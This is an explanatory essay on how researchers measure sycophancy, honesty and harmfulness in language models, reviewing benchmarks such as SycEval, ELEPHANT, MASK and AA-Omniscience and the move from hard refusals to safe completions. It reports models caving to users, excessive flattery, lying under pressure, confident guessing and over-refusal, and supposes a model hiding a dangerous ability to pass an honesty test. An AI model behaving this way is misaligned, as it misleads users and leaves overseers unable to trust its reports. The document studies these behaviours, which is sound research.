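The problem would be serious for a harmfulness benchmark whose items were chosen the way PANAS's were. Its developers might drop items about leaks of private data because they correlated with no other items, even though such leaks hurt people. It is safer to decide which harms to include, and roughly how much each one matters, before looking at any correlations. Publishing the score for each harm would then let people who disagree with the weights apply their own.

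## Sycophancy: one tendency or several

Sycophancy may be one tendency or, like harmfulness, a sum of separate parts. A weak correlation between a test of flattery and a test of whether models abandon their answers when users disagree would count against the tests only if sycophancy is one tendency, since separate parts need not correlate.

### Agreement, praise and face

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the truth. If a user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5, the agreement is sycophantic, provided the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. If the user claims 6 and the model answers 6, the agreement is genuine.

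Praise is different, since a model can correct a mistake and still call the user brilliant. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) counts praise as sycophantic when it exceeds what the quality of the user's contribution and the user's expected ability warrant. Congratulating an engineer on a simple sum is therefore excessive, though the same praise would be fine for a five-year-old. The 2025 study used a looser definition that covered any exaggerated praise of the user.

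*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a broader tendency, social sycophancy, as excessive preservation of a user's "face", the self-image a person wants to maintain in front of others. Its benchmark covers five behaviours: comforting without criticism, endorsing bad conduct, hedging, suggesting ways to cope instead of ways to change the situation, and accepting the user's assumptions. For example, one person who was nearly hit by a car while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A reply that only gives tips accepts the assumption that less fear would be better.

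Three hard cases show where these definitions need care.

**Yielding to a good argument.** A model should correct its mistake when a user points it out, but *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counts this as "progressive" sycophancy. It reports sycophancy in 58.19% of cases and progressive sycophancy in 43.52%, so about three-quarters of what it counted was movement towards the right answer. Some of these changes may still have been caving, because a model that accepts any correction will sometimes accept a true one. Researchers could test for this by pairing the same correction with good and bad arguments. A model that responds to reasons should change its answer more often when the argument is good.

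When a model doesn't know the answer to a question, it can agree with the user without abandoning a better judgement. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) calls this "uninformed deference" and reserves "true sycophancy" for deference on questions that the model first answered correctly. On a multiple-choice question, that first correct answer can be a lucky guess, so asking each question several times is safer.

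Telling a bereaved person that their grief is understandable is not sycophantic, but it would count as emotional validation in ELEPHANT, which doesn't assess whether the comfort was appropriate. Cheng and colleagues instead compare models with people, and found emotional validation in 76% of models' replies and 22% of people's. But people who answer strangers' questions may be too brusque to set the standard. A better rule is to separate the user's feelings from their beliefs. If a grieving user insists, without evidence, that the doctors killed their father, a model can comfort them without agreeing.

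### Updating or caving

In many conversations there is no right answer to check against, and the user's opinion may be useful evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, deal with both problems by comparing a model's probabilities with each other. They ask the model how likely an outcome X is, how likely some evidence E would be if X were true, and how likely E would be if X were false. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of X that the model should state after learning E:

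P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a model assigns a 50% chance to a negotiation ending in a deal. It is then told of a concession that it rates as 60% likely if a deal is coming and 30% likely if not. Its estimate should rise to 67%. If it gives 80% after the user adds "I believe they'll reach a deal", the extra 13 points could come from caving to the user or from treating the user's opinion as evidence.

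Atwell and colleagues therefore add a condition in which somebody else, with a randomly chosen first name, holds the same opinion. If the model gives 73% in that condition, part of the increase does not depend on the opinion being the user's. They measure shifts in log odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], because percentage points would understate changes near 0% or 100%. In this example, the total shift is 0.69, of which 0.30 also occurs for the third party and 0.39 is specific to the user.

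They tested six models on moral judgements, cultural norms and predictions of how conversations would end. When each case used one direct question, the user-specific shift was significant for every model, ranging from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. For GPT-4o mini the total shift was 0.40, but 0.32 of it also occurred for the third party, leaving 0.08 specific to the user. A test that compared only prompts with and without the user's opinion would therefore have overstated this model's sycophancy about fivefold.

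The baseline is imperfect because a user may know more about their own situation than a stranger does, which would make some of the extra shift reasonable. Atwell and colleagues also point out an error in the other direction, since mentioning only one outside opinion may hint that the user shares it. The rankings are still fairly stable. When the researchers averaged five answers per question instead of taking one, the sizes of the shifts changed a lot, but the order of the six models hardly did (ρ = 0.89).

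Their results also show why sycophancy doesn't always increase error. The user's opinion increased GPT-4o mini's error by 0.097 when the model had already raised its probability too far, but reduced the error by 0.104 when the model had not raised it far enough. The overall change was close to zero, although the model was sycophantic in both cases.

### The predicted links

With the behaviours defined, the network can be written down. "Caving" here means sycophantic agreement on questions that the model can answer correctly.

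| Prediction | Data points | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Two tests of caving rank models alike | Models | At least one test is faulty |
| Caving rises as the user insists more | One question under increasing pressure | The model is reacting to wording and not to pressure |
| Caving falls as confidence rises | Questions put to one model | The theory or the measure of confidence is wrong |
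| Caving is almost unrelated to accuracy without pressure | Models | The score partly measures ignorance |
| Caving is almost unrelated to obeying formatting requests | Models | The score partly measures instruction-following |
| Caving and excessive praise rise together | Models | They are separate tendencies, and both tests may be fine |

The evidence on insistence is mixed. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), all three models tested caved more after several rounds of pressure than after one. But the effect of pushback that contained no argument or alternative answer varied widely between models. Llama-3.1-8B caved on 38.6% of questions, slightly more than after one stated opinion (32.8%), while Mistral-7B caved on 10.7% and Gemma-2-9B on 0.8%. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) reports that the form of the pressure mattered more than its strength in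 five models that reason about images. The network should therefore define insistence narrowly, for instance as the number of times a user repeats the same claim in the same words. SycEval can't test insistence defined this way because, as *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) points out, it varies the timing and strength of the pushback together.

Data from real conversations are consistent with the prediction but can't confirm it. Anthropic found sycophancy in 18% of conversations in which users pushed back and 9% of those in which they didn't. But users may push back more on the topics where Claude is most sycophantic even without pushback.

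One result seems to contradict the prediction about confidence. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* reports that, across six languages, models tended to cave more in the languages where they were more accurate. For Qwen on MMLU, the correlation was 0.88. However, this correlation is across six languages, whereas the prediction is about questions put to one model. A model may also cave more in a language it knows well because it understands the user's objection better. The result is better evidence about how caving relates to knowledge, since it suggests that ignorance alone doesn't explain caving.

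*The Granularity Gap* (2026) appears to suggest the opposite, because it reports a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness in 8,830 cases from Gemini models. But the correlation could easily come from the LLM judge, as the paper acknowledges. A single judge gave both scores in one reply, and 94% of the untruthfulness scores were at the bottom of the scale.

Instruction-following needs a separate test. A researcher could add "ignore my opinion when you answer" to the prompt. If a model defers to the user's opinion because it treats it as an instruction, adding this sentence should reduce or eliminate the deference.

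### What experts call sycophancy

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by whether the model responds to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or subtly. Open agreement with checkable errors appeared in 44 papers, open praise in 12, and subtle deference to a user's supposed competence in only one.

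They then asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Almost all the experts (94.3%) agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed on what it is. The reliability of one expert's ratings was only 0.18, while the average of all 106 had a reliability of 0.96. Averaging *k* raters raises a single rater's reliability *r* to *kr*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*], which gives only 0.40 for three experts. Two benchmarks, each based on a different three experts' idea of sycophancy, could therefore differ a lot.

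The experts gave the highest rating to dropping a correct answer after pushback. They rated open and subtle support for a user's position about equally (1.13 and 1.20), but rated open behaviour towards the user as a person much higher than subtle behaviour (1.15 and 0.14). The choice of examples may explain part of that gap, because the subtle ones included mirroring the user's communication style and a generally positive tone, which are not clear cases of sycophancy.

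### Two rankings of Gemini

Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model, while ELEPHANT ranks it as the least. If both measured one tendency, at least one of them would have to be wrong. Ye and colleagues think the benchmarks measure different things, since SycEval tests whether models change their answers in response to factual rebuttals and ELEPHANT tests how they give personal advice. Cheng and colleagues had already concluded from such reversals that factual sycophancy can't predict social sycophancy.

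The explanation is plausible, but the reversal is weak evidence for it. The three models Fanous and colleagues tested had similar rates, from 56.71% for ChatGPT-4o to 62.47% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Cheng and colleagues tested a different version of Gemini, 1.5 Flash. Even if the versions had matched, the reversal could be chance, because two unrelated rankings of three models are exact opposites one time in six.

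Each score also has its own problems. SycEval's overall rate includes every change from a wrong answer to a right one. *FIGS* (2026) repeated part of SycEval on 400 samples with two different LLM graders. One grader flagged 93 replies as sycophantic and the other flagged 40, but both flagged only 29 of the same replies. About half of the replies that each grader flagged were changes from a wrong answer to a right one.

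Gemini's low score on ELEPHANT may partly reflect harshness. One part of the benchmark uses posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When Gemini had to give a one-word verdict, it excused only 18% of the people whom Reddit users had blamed, the lowest rate of the eight models. But it also blamed 47% of the people whom Reddit users had excused, the highest rate. GPT-4o excused 52% and blamed 5%.

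### How sycophancy looks to readers

The closest thing to a published nomological network for sycophancy is in Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), *The Social Sycophancy Scale*. They recruited three samples online, of 291, 291 and 295 people. Each person read one conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated the chatbot. The first study began with 30 statements, and the second reduced them to eight, which fall into three groups:

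- uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint
- obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery
- excitement, such as enthusiasm about the conversation

The third study confirmed this structure reasonably well on new conversations. A general factor accounted for 70% of the variance in total scores in the second study and 61% in the third. Rehani and colleagues take this as evidence of one underlying construct with three distinct facets.

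In both studies, the researchers had instructed some chatbots to agree and flatter and others to challenge the user. Readers gave the first group higher average scores on a five-point scale, 4.09 versus 2.70 in the second study and 3.94 versus 2.92 in the third. This difference is good evidence that the scale responds to sycophancy, but the design weakens the evidence for a single construct. Because the instructions changed agreement and flattery together, the two would correlate across all readers even if they were otherwise unrelated.

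Uncritical agreement and obsequiousness correlated at 0.61 and 0.49 across all readers. If the two groups were equal in size, the correlations among people who read the same type of chatbot were only about 0.22 and 0.27, estimated from the published averages and standard deviations. Most of their apparent unity therefore came from the experiment's design.

The table gives the correlations with other ratings, with the second study first and the third study after it.

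| Part of the scale | Empathy | Trust | Quality of information | Intention to use the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scale | 0.32, 0.24 | −0.08, −0.11 | −0.11, −0.11 | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Uncritical agreement | 0.34, 0.34 | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.08, 0.00 | 0.01, 0.07 |
| Obsequiousness | 0.09, −0.06 | −0.26, −0.34 | −0.27, −0.33 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Excitement | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.24, 0.25 | 0.26, 0.26 | 0.29, 0.32 |

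People trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more. These effects roughly cancel out, so the first row shows almost no effect of sycophancy on trust. The pattern is fairly convincing because it recurred with new people and new conversations. But each reader gave all the ratings, so a general liking for the chatbot may explain part of it.

The network is built from readers' impressions of conversations, so it doesn't show that more sycophantic models are more empathetic, or even that the users in those conversations would have felt the same way as the readers. Links between perceptions may not hold for models' behaviour. For instance, readers who found a chatbot sycophantic also tended to find it agreeable (0.47 and 0.26). But when *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play characters who varied in agreeableness, the correlation between agreeableness and sycophancy ranged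 from −0.29 in one model to 0.85 in another.

Rehani and colleagues also had three language models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and concluded that automated raters can rate conversations the way people do. But GPT-4 differed from people on excitement. On average, it rated the sycophantic chatbots 2.2 points more excited than the challenging ones, while people rated them about 0.4 points more excited. GPT-4's ratings on every statement may reflect one overall assessment of each chatbot, which would make sycophancy look more unified than it is.

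### Changing one behaviour at a time

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues tried to separate the behaviours inside models. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations over examples of a behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it, which gives a "direction" for the behaviour. Adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model answers, a technique called steering, should make the behaviour more common.

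The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both kinds of agreement throughout the main model, Qwen3-30B. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the model's layers, while the largest side effect on another behaviour averaged 1.0 point. For praise, the figures were 9.3 and 0.4 points. If one mechanism produced both sycophantic agreement and praise, strengthening either should have strengthened the other.

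Steering separated the behaviours less cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points, but it also changed another behaviour by 7.9 points. That was more than the 7.1-point change in sycophantic agreement from steering along the sycophantic agreement direction. The researchers created the examples of praise by inserting compliments such as "You are fantastic", so the praise direction may represent complimentary wording more than a disposition to flatter.

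The evidence that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate is weaker. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly all the correct claims and almost none of the incorrect ones. A single general habit of agreement could therefore have produced the same results. Strengthening it would have increased only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already near its maximum, and weakening it would have reduced only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero. The directions for the two kinds of agreement did diverge in the middle layers, but this could happen if the model represents "I am agreeing" and "this claim is true" separately.

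Other researchers have steered "sycophancy" as a whole with a single direction. This is consistent with these results, because a direction computed from a mixture of flattery and caving will overlap with the directions for both, so it can change both even if they are separate.

### What one score can hide

If praise and agreement are separate tendencies, a single sycophancy score combines them, and its meaning depends on which behaviors it includes. Suppose a developer reduces caving from 30% to 10% of replies, while excessive praise stays at 30%. The average of the two rates falls by a third, but someone who asks for feedback on a poem will notice no improvement. Something similar may have happened with GPT-5. OpenAI reported changes designed to reduce its sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues note that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

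Even a score for praise alone depends on the topic and wording of the prompts. In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer and colleagues found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies to moral reasoning but 1.3% of its replies to economics answers. Adding "What do you think?" to the prompt raised GPT-5.4's overall rate from 7.1% to 15.2%. Developers should therefore report caving, praise and social sycophancy separately, and say which topics they tested.

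The main reply is that separate behaviours can still share a cause in training, whereas steering shows only what happens inside one finished model. If the people who rate answers like both agreement and flattery, training on their preferences could strengthen two separate mechanisms, and the behaviours would then correlate across models. Of the experts Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% considered preference training the main cause of sycophancy.

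Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in datasets used for preference training. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more hedging than the rejected ones, but did not differ significantly in accepting the user's assumptions or in avoiding direct action. Training on these data therefore rewards some forms of sycophancy, and the others may have other causes. In experiments, training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks factual, opinion-based and social sycophancy through the stages of training.

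Caving and flattery would not be interchangeable even if they had a shared cause. Suppose a developer rewards a model for caving to users but never for flattering them. If flattery increases anyway, a test of caving gives some indication of flattery even in models trained on different preferences. If flattery increases only when the developer rewards it too, the correlation between the two behaviours could disappear when developers change what they reward.

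## Honesty, told apart from accuracy and calibration

A model that drops a correct answer to please a user is probably asserting something it doesn't believe, so sycophantic agreement can be a form of dishonesty. But models also make false statements because they are instructed to, or because they have the facts wrong. Researchers measuring honesty have to tell these cases apart.

### Belief, assertion and confidence

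A model is honest if it asserts what it believes, and accurate if what it believes is true. A question about the capital of Australia shows the four possible combinations:

| | Assertion matches belief | Assertion doesn't match belief |
|---|---|---|
| Belief is true | Believes it is Canberra, says "Canberra" (honest and accurate) | Believes it is Canberra, says "Sydney" (a lie) |
| Belief is false | Believes it is Sydney, says "Sydney" (an honest mistake) | Believes it is Sydney, says "Canberra" (dishonest, although the statement is true) |

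A test that checks only whether the answer is true passes both replies of "Canberra", even though one is dishonest, and fails the reply that is an honest mistake. The older benchmark TruthfulQA had this flaw, although developers often treated it as a test of honesty.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate, and it abstains if it declines to answer when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

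These definitions lead to three predictions:

- Pressure to deceive should lower a model's honesty, but shouldn't change the beliefs it reports in a separate, neutral conversation.
- Across models, general capability should raise accuracy but need not raise honesty.
- A model shouldn't be able to pass an honesty test merely by knowing more.

The second prediction is weak for honesty because it allows honesty to rise, fall or stay level. The third is stricter, and it should also hold in reverse, since a model shouldn't pass by knowing less either.

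### How MASK scores a lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's assertions match its beliefs. Each of its 1,500 examples is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%.

To find out what a model believes, the researchers ask it about the proposition three times in a neutral way. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. If the answers conflict or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief".

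They then put the model in a situation where telling the truth conflicts with another goal. These human-written pressure prompts fall into six types. In one type, the model receives private facts and is encouraged to tell the user a different story. In others, it has to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, produce statistics or stand by an earlier false claim.

An LLM judge identifies the answer each reply commits the model to, and a program compares the answer given under pressure with the model's belief. If they differ, the reply counts as a lie. A reply such as "Some people say" doesn't commit the model to an answer, so it counts as evasion. The researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, and their verdicts on lying matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases.

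Most models lied often on MASK, with rates of 63% for Grok 2 and 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Across 27 models from five families, training compute had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Even if the 27 models were independent, the 95% interval for the honesty correlation would run from about −0.80 to −0.28. MASK avoids TruthfulQA's flaw because bigger models that know more don't get better honesty scores.

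The first prediction is harder to check. The neutral conversation contains no pressure, so beliefs reported there would look unchanged even if the pressure prompt had altered what the model took to be true. In the closest check, Ren and colleagues released GPT-4o from its role after it had replied under pressure and asked whether its reply had been truthful. Its answers agreed with MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasions. This is less impressive given that a model that always said it had lied would have agreed in about 67% of cases, the share of GPT-4o's non-evasive replies that were lies.

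### Passing by knowing less

MASK's main honesty score is the percentage of examples on which a model does not lie, so evasions and cases where the model has no belief both raise it. Llama 3.2 1B has the best score of the 32 models in the published results, partly because it often has no belief to contradict. It is one of the smallest models and has the second-lowest accuracy (23%).

Two other scores can be calculated from the published results, and the conclusion depends on which one is used. The last column gives the Pearson correlation with accuracy implied by these results.

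| Score | Llama 3.2 1B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Correlation with accuracy, 32 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't lie | 87% | 73% | −0.70 |
| Honest, as a share of honest and lying replies | 51% | 64% | −0.54 |
| Openly honest, as a share of all examples | 14% | 48% | 0.21 |

Ren and colleagues knew about this problem and reran the analysis without the "no belief" cases. The negative correlation between honesty and training computation became weaker. On a stricter score, which counts a model as lying if it lies in any of ten attempts, the correlation disappeared. In a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers said, rightly, it seems, that they were confident that honesty doesn't improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

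No single score is obviously fairest. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The MASK Benchmark* suggested leaving evasive replies out of the score because they are neither clearly honest nor clearly dishonest. One of the researchers replied that a model that always evades should get a lying rate of 0%, and that dropping different examples for different models might make comparisons unfair. Publishing separate rates for honest, evasive and lying replies, along with the "no belief" cases, would avoid having to choose a single score.

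The choice of prompts could also have produced some of the negative correlation. According to Scale Labs, people wrote the prompts to catch out particular models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Older models such as Llama 2, which were trained with less computation, may have looked more honest because they weren't among the listed targets.

Later results fit the view that honesty depends heavily on how developers train a model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a study using the MASK approach that found large differences between model families, even at similar size and accuracy. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives honesty scores of around 45% for Code World Model and 88.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, counting only cases where the testers could identify what the model knew. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended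 Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that steering Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty, without changing its size, raised its score from 53.6% to as much as 81.2%.

### Other measures that should agree

Some convergent evidence supports MASK. Ren and colleagues asked models to choose between outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet or falsifying a financial report, and estimated how much each model preferred the honest ones. Models with a stronger preference for honesty lied less on MASK. The correlation was −0.52 over all examples and stronger when the "no belief" cases were excluded. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods are so different, and because models' descriptions of themselves often fail to match their behaviour.

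*Lies We Can See* (2026) had 12 models play a social deduction game in which an impostor has to deceive the other players. The researchers expected models with high honesty scores on MASK to win less often as the impostor, but found no clear relationship. GPT-5, for example, scored high on honesty and won about as often as the average model.

This result is only weak evidence against MASK. With 12 models, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.73 or larger. The theory behind the prediction is also doubtful, because MASK measures how often a model lies and the game measures how well it can lie. Someone can be honest and still be good at poker, for example, because the players have all agreed to the bluffing.

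### Role-play

The poker example raises a problem for MASK itself. An actor who says "I am the Prince of Denmark" isn't lying, because nobody is meant to believe it. Likewise, if a model treats a pressure prompt as role-play, its reply may not be an assertion, and then the table of beliefs and assertions doesn't apply. Ren and colleagues include the intent to mislead in their definition of lying, but they rely on the scenario to create that intent and don't check for it in each reply.

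Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this happens often. One MASK prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has to tell the President whether classified documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely said they were, but surrounded the statement with stage directions about the agent's posture and steady voice. Three of the four Google models they tested rated most types of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that an AI safety researcher would.

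These answers don't prove that the models noticed anything odd before being asked. Ren and colleagues also tried to exclude obvious fiction. Some MASK prompts ask for text, such as disinformation, that could deceive other people whatever the model thinks of the scenario. But about half of the disinformation prompts ask for the falsehood directly, according to Scale Labs, and a model that writes a false article at a user's request isn't deceiving that user. A high lying rate on these prompts may reflect harmful compliance more than dishonesty.

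Developers already use MASK scores to make decisions. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses MASK to measure deception. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the company had set a 50% limit on dishonesty and then released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI argued that few people would use the model as a general assistant. That could be a reasonable argument about what MASK scores mean for a coding tool, but it would need evidence, such as evidence that the model truthfully reports whether its code passed the tests.

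### Guessing when the answer is unknown

MASK doesn't penalize a model for having no belief. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a test of what models do in that situation. It comes from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis and originally had 6,000 difficult factual questions. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The firm's "hallucination rate" is a guessing rate:

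guessing rate = incorrect answers / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate can be much higher than the share of all questions answered incorrectly. Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 50% in October 2026, but its other published scores imply that it answered about 17% of the questions incorrectly.

The rates differ greatly between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol in November. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, gives 50% for GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

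Capability can't explain most of the variation in guessing rates. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60 and 59 on Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability, but their guessing rates were 11% and 50%. Jackson and colleagues had found a year earlier that overall intelligence didn't reliably predict a low rate. The lowest rate the firm recorded in September 2026 was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

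This is fairly good evidence that abstention is separate from capability, but a few models from three companies can't show that the two are unrelated. The more capable Carbon guessed more often than Gemini 4 Argon, and GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra, but two pairs are too few to establish a trend.

The guessing rate isn't a pure measure of self-knowledge either. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and are perfectly calibrated. Each is 90% confident on 60 questions and 20% confident on another 40. The first model answers only the 60 questions it is confident about, and gets 54 right and 6 wrong. The second answers all 100, and gets 62 right and 38 wrong. Their guessing rates are 13% and 100%, although their knowledge and calibration are identical. The second model also looks more accurate, because 8 of its 40 low-confidence guesses were right.

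In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon scored 23 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on overall capability but 5 points lower on the accuracy of its factual answers. It may have withheld answers that it would have got right. A second run in which it has to answer every question would show how many of the withheld answers were correct.

The same article puts Argon's guessing rate at 15%. A month later, on a new version of the test, Argon's rate was 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's had hardly changed, from 51% to 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains that the new version dropped questions that had become too easy. Guessing rates are therefore comparable only when they come from the same questions.

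A model can score high on honesty on MASK and still guess often. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists 88.3% honesty for gpt-oss-120b, yet Jackson and colleagues single it out as one of the models that guess too often. One model can't establish a correlation, but it shows that a model's refusing to contradict a belief and admitting that it has none are different behaviors.

Confident guesses are a hard case for the definition of honesty. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reproduces a question from the test about the year the philosopher Paul Redding introduced a certain phrase. Suppose a model confidently but wrongly answers "2007". It is probably making an honest mistake if it gives 2007 in every new conversation, but if its answer changes each time, it has no belief about the year. Such a guess isn't a lie, because it doesn't contradict anything the model believes, but it isn't honest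 either, because the model asserts something it doesn't believe. MASK's main score counts these guesses as favourably as honest replies, so a full account of a model's honesty also needs the guessing rate.

### Whether models have stable beliefs

A more basic objection is that models may have no beliefs for their answers to contradict. If a model produces whatever answer suits the prompt, two conflicting answers are evidence of inconsistency but not of dishonesty.

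Ren and colleagues reply by defining a belief as an answer that stays consistent when nobody is applying pressure. They found that larger models pass the consistency checks more often. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested the idea by inferring a single degree of belief from a model's outputs and checking whether it predicted the model's responses to new prompts. For highly capable models, the predictions were accurate enough to be useful. The objection is therefore weaker for the best current models than for small ones, and honesty scores are least meaningful for the least capable models.

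The way researchers check for consistency matters because a model can answer consistently without holding a belief. A model that chose between two answers at random would give the same one three times in a row 25% of the time. A model that said "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the question, would do so 73% of the time. MASK's indirect questions should catch some of these cases, but the benchmark uses them only for yes-or-no propositions.

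Repeating a question word for word can also miss beliefs that depend on its wording. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), models estimated probabilities under a standard prompt and under one that named mean squared error as the scoring rule. On one dataset, a Llama model's estimates had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points when the researchers repeated the standard prompt, but typically differed by 25 points between the two prompts. For the GPT and DeepSeek models, rewording changed the estimates about as much as repetition did, on average. Researchers should therefore check consistency across several wordings, separately for each model.

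Even a thorough check of a model's belief in a neutral conversation can't show that the model holds the same belief in a different one. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival company's model. Gemini kept to this identity under ordinary questioning, but not when the prompt said "pretend". The researchers think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but a test that measured Gemini's belief about its identity in a neutral conversation beforehand would classify the statement as a lie.

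MASK's prompts seem to work differently. When Smith and colleagues told the model after these prompts that it could stop role-playing, it almost always returned to its usual identity. This makes it less likely that the prompts had changed its beliefs and more likely that it had been acting. To conclude that the model lied, researchers need to show both that it kept its belief and that it intended the reader to accept the false statement.

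A consistency check also can't detect a model that gives the same false answer everywhere. If a model hid a dangerous ability in both neutral and pressured conversations, its statements would match its apparent belief and MASK would score it as honest. This is one reason to develop probes for deception in a model's internal activations.

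## Harmfulness, refusal and over-refusal

An honest reply can be harmful, for example if it gives accurate instructions for a burglary. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and many safety benchmarks measure safety by counting refusals. But refusal and harmlessness need separate measures, because a reply can refuse and still contain harmful information, or be safe without refusing.

### Four measures behind one safety score

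Suppose someone asks a model how to get into a house without a key. If the house belongs to a neighbour, the model has to recognize that the request is harmful. It may then refuse, or it may give help that a burglar could use. If the user is locked out of their own home, refusing is a mistake. A single "safety" score can therefore mix four things: judging whether a request is harmful, refusing harmful requests, giving harmful help in response to them, and refusing harmless requests (over-refusal).

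Many replies to harmful requests are hard to sort into refusals and harmful compliance:

| Reply | Is it a refusal? | Is it harmful? |
|---|---|---|
| Politely declines, but gives away the key step while explaining why | Yes | Yes |
| Tries to help, but the instructions don't work | No | Not in effect, though the model was willing |
| Explains in general terms how burglars choose houses | No | No |

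A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would pass the polite refusal and fail the general explanation. The failed attempt is harder to classify because it does no damage now, but an equally willing and more capable model would. Such attempts should count toward a score meant to reflect the model's willingness to do harm, but not toward one meant to predict damage.

*Risk and Refusal* (2026) distinguishes refusing harmful assistance from refusing to engage with a person who needs help. People who tell a model about suicidal thoughts are typically expressing distress, not asking for a method. A model can withhold dangerous information and keep talking to them, or it can end the conversation. A benchmark with only one label for refusals does not distinguish between these replies.

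### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show why this was brittle in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework mixture from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the one with slightly more suspicious wording.

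For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to "safe completions", which focus on what the reply contains. During reinforcement learning, each reply gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. A full answer to a dangerous request might have *s* = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A bare refusal might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.1, for a reward of 0.1. A reply that withholds the dangerous details but offers general information or a safe alternative might have *s* = 1 and *h* = 0.6, for a reward of 0.6, the highest of the three.

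Yuan and colleagues used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse and the other was trained on safe completions. The safe-completion model was safer when the user's intent was unclear, and about as safe when the request was openly malicious. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more helpful, by over a point on a four-point scale. Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its replies safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

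A benchmark that counts refusals could easily rank the better of these models as less safe. As more developers adopt this kind of training, the correlation between refusal and harmlessness should weaken, even if researchers measure both perfectly. Researchers who propose a network that predicts a strong correlation should therefore state which kind of safety training they assume.

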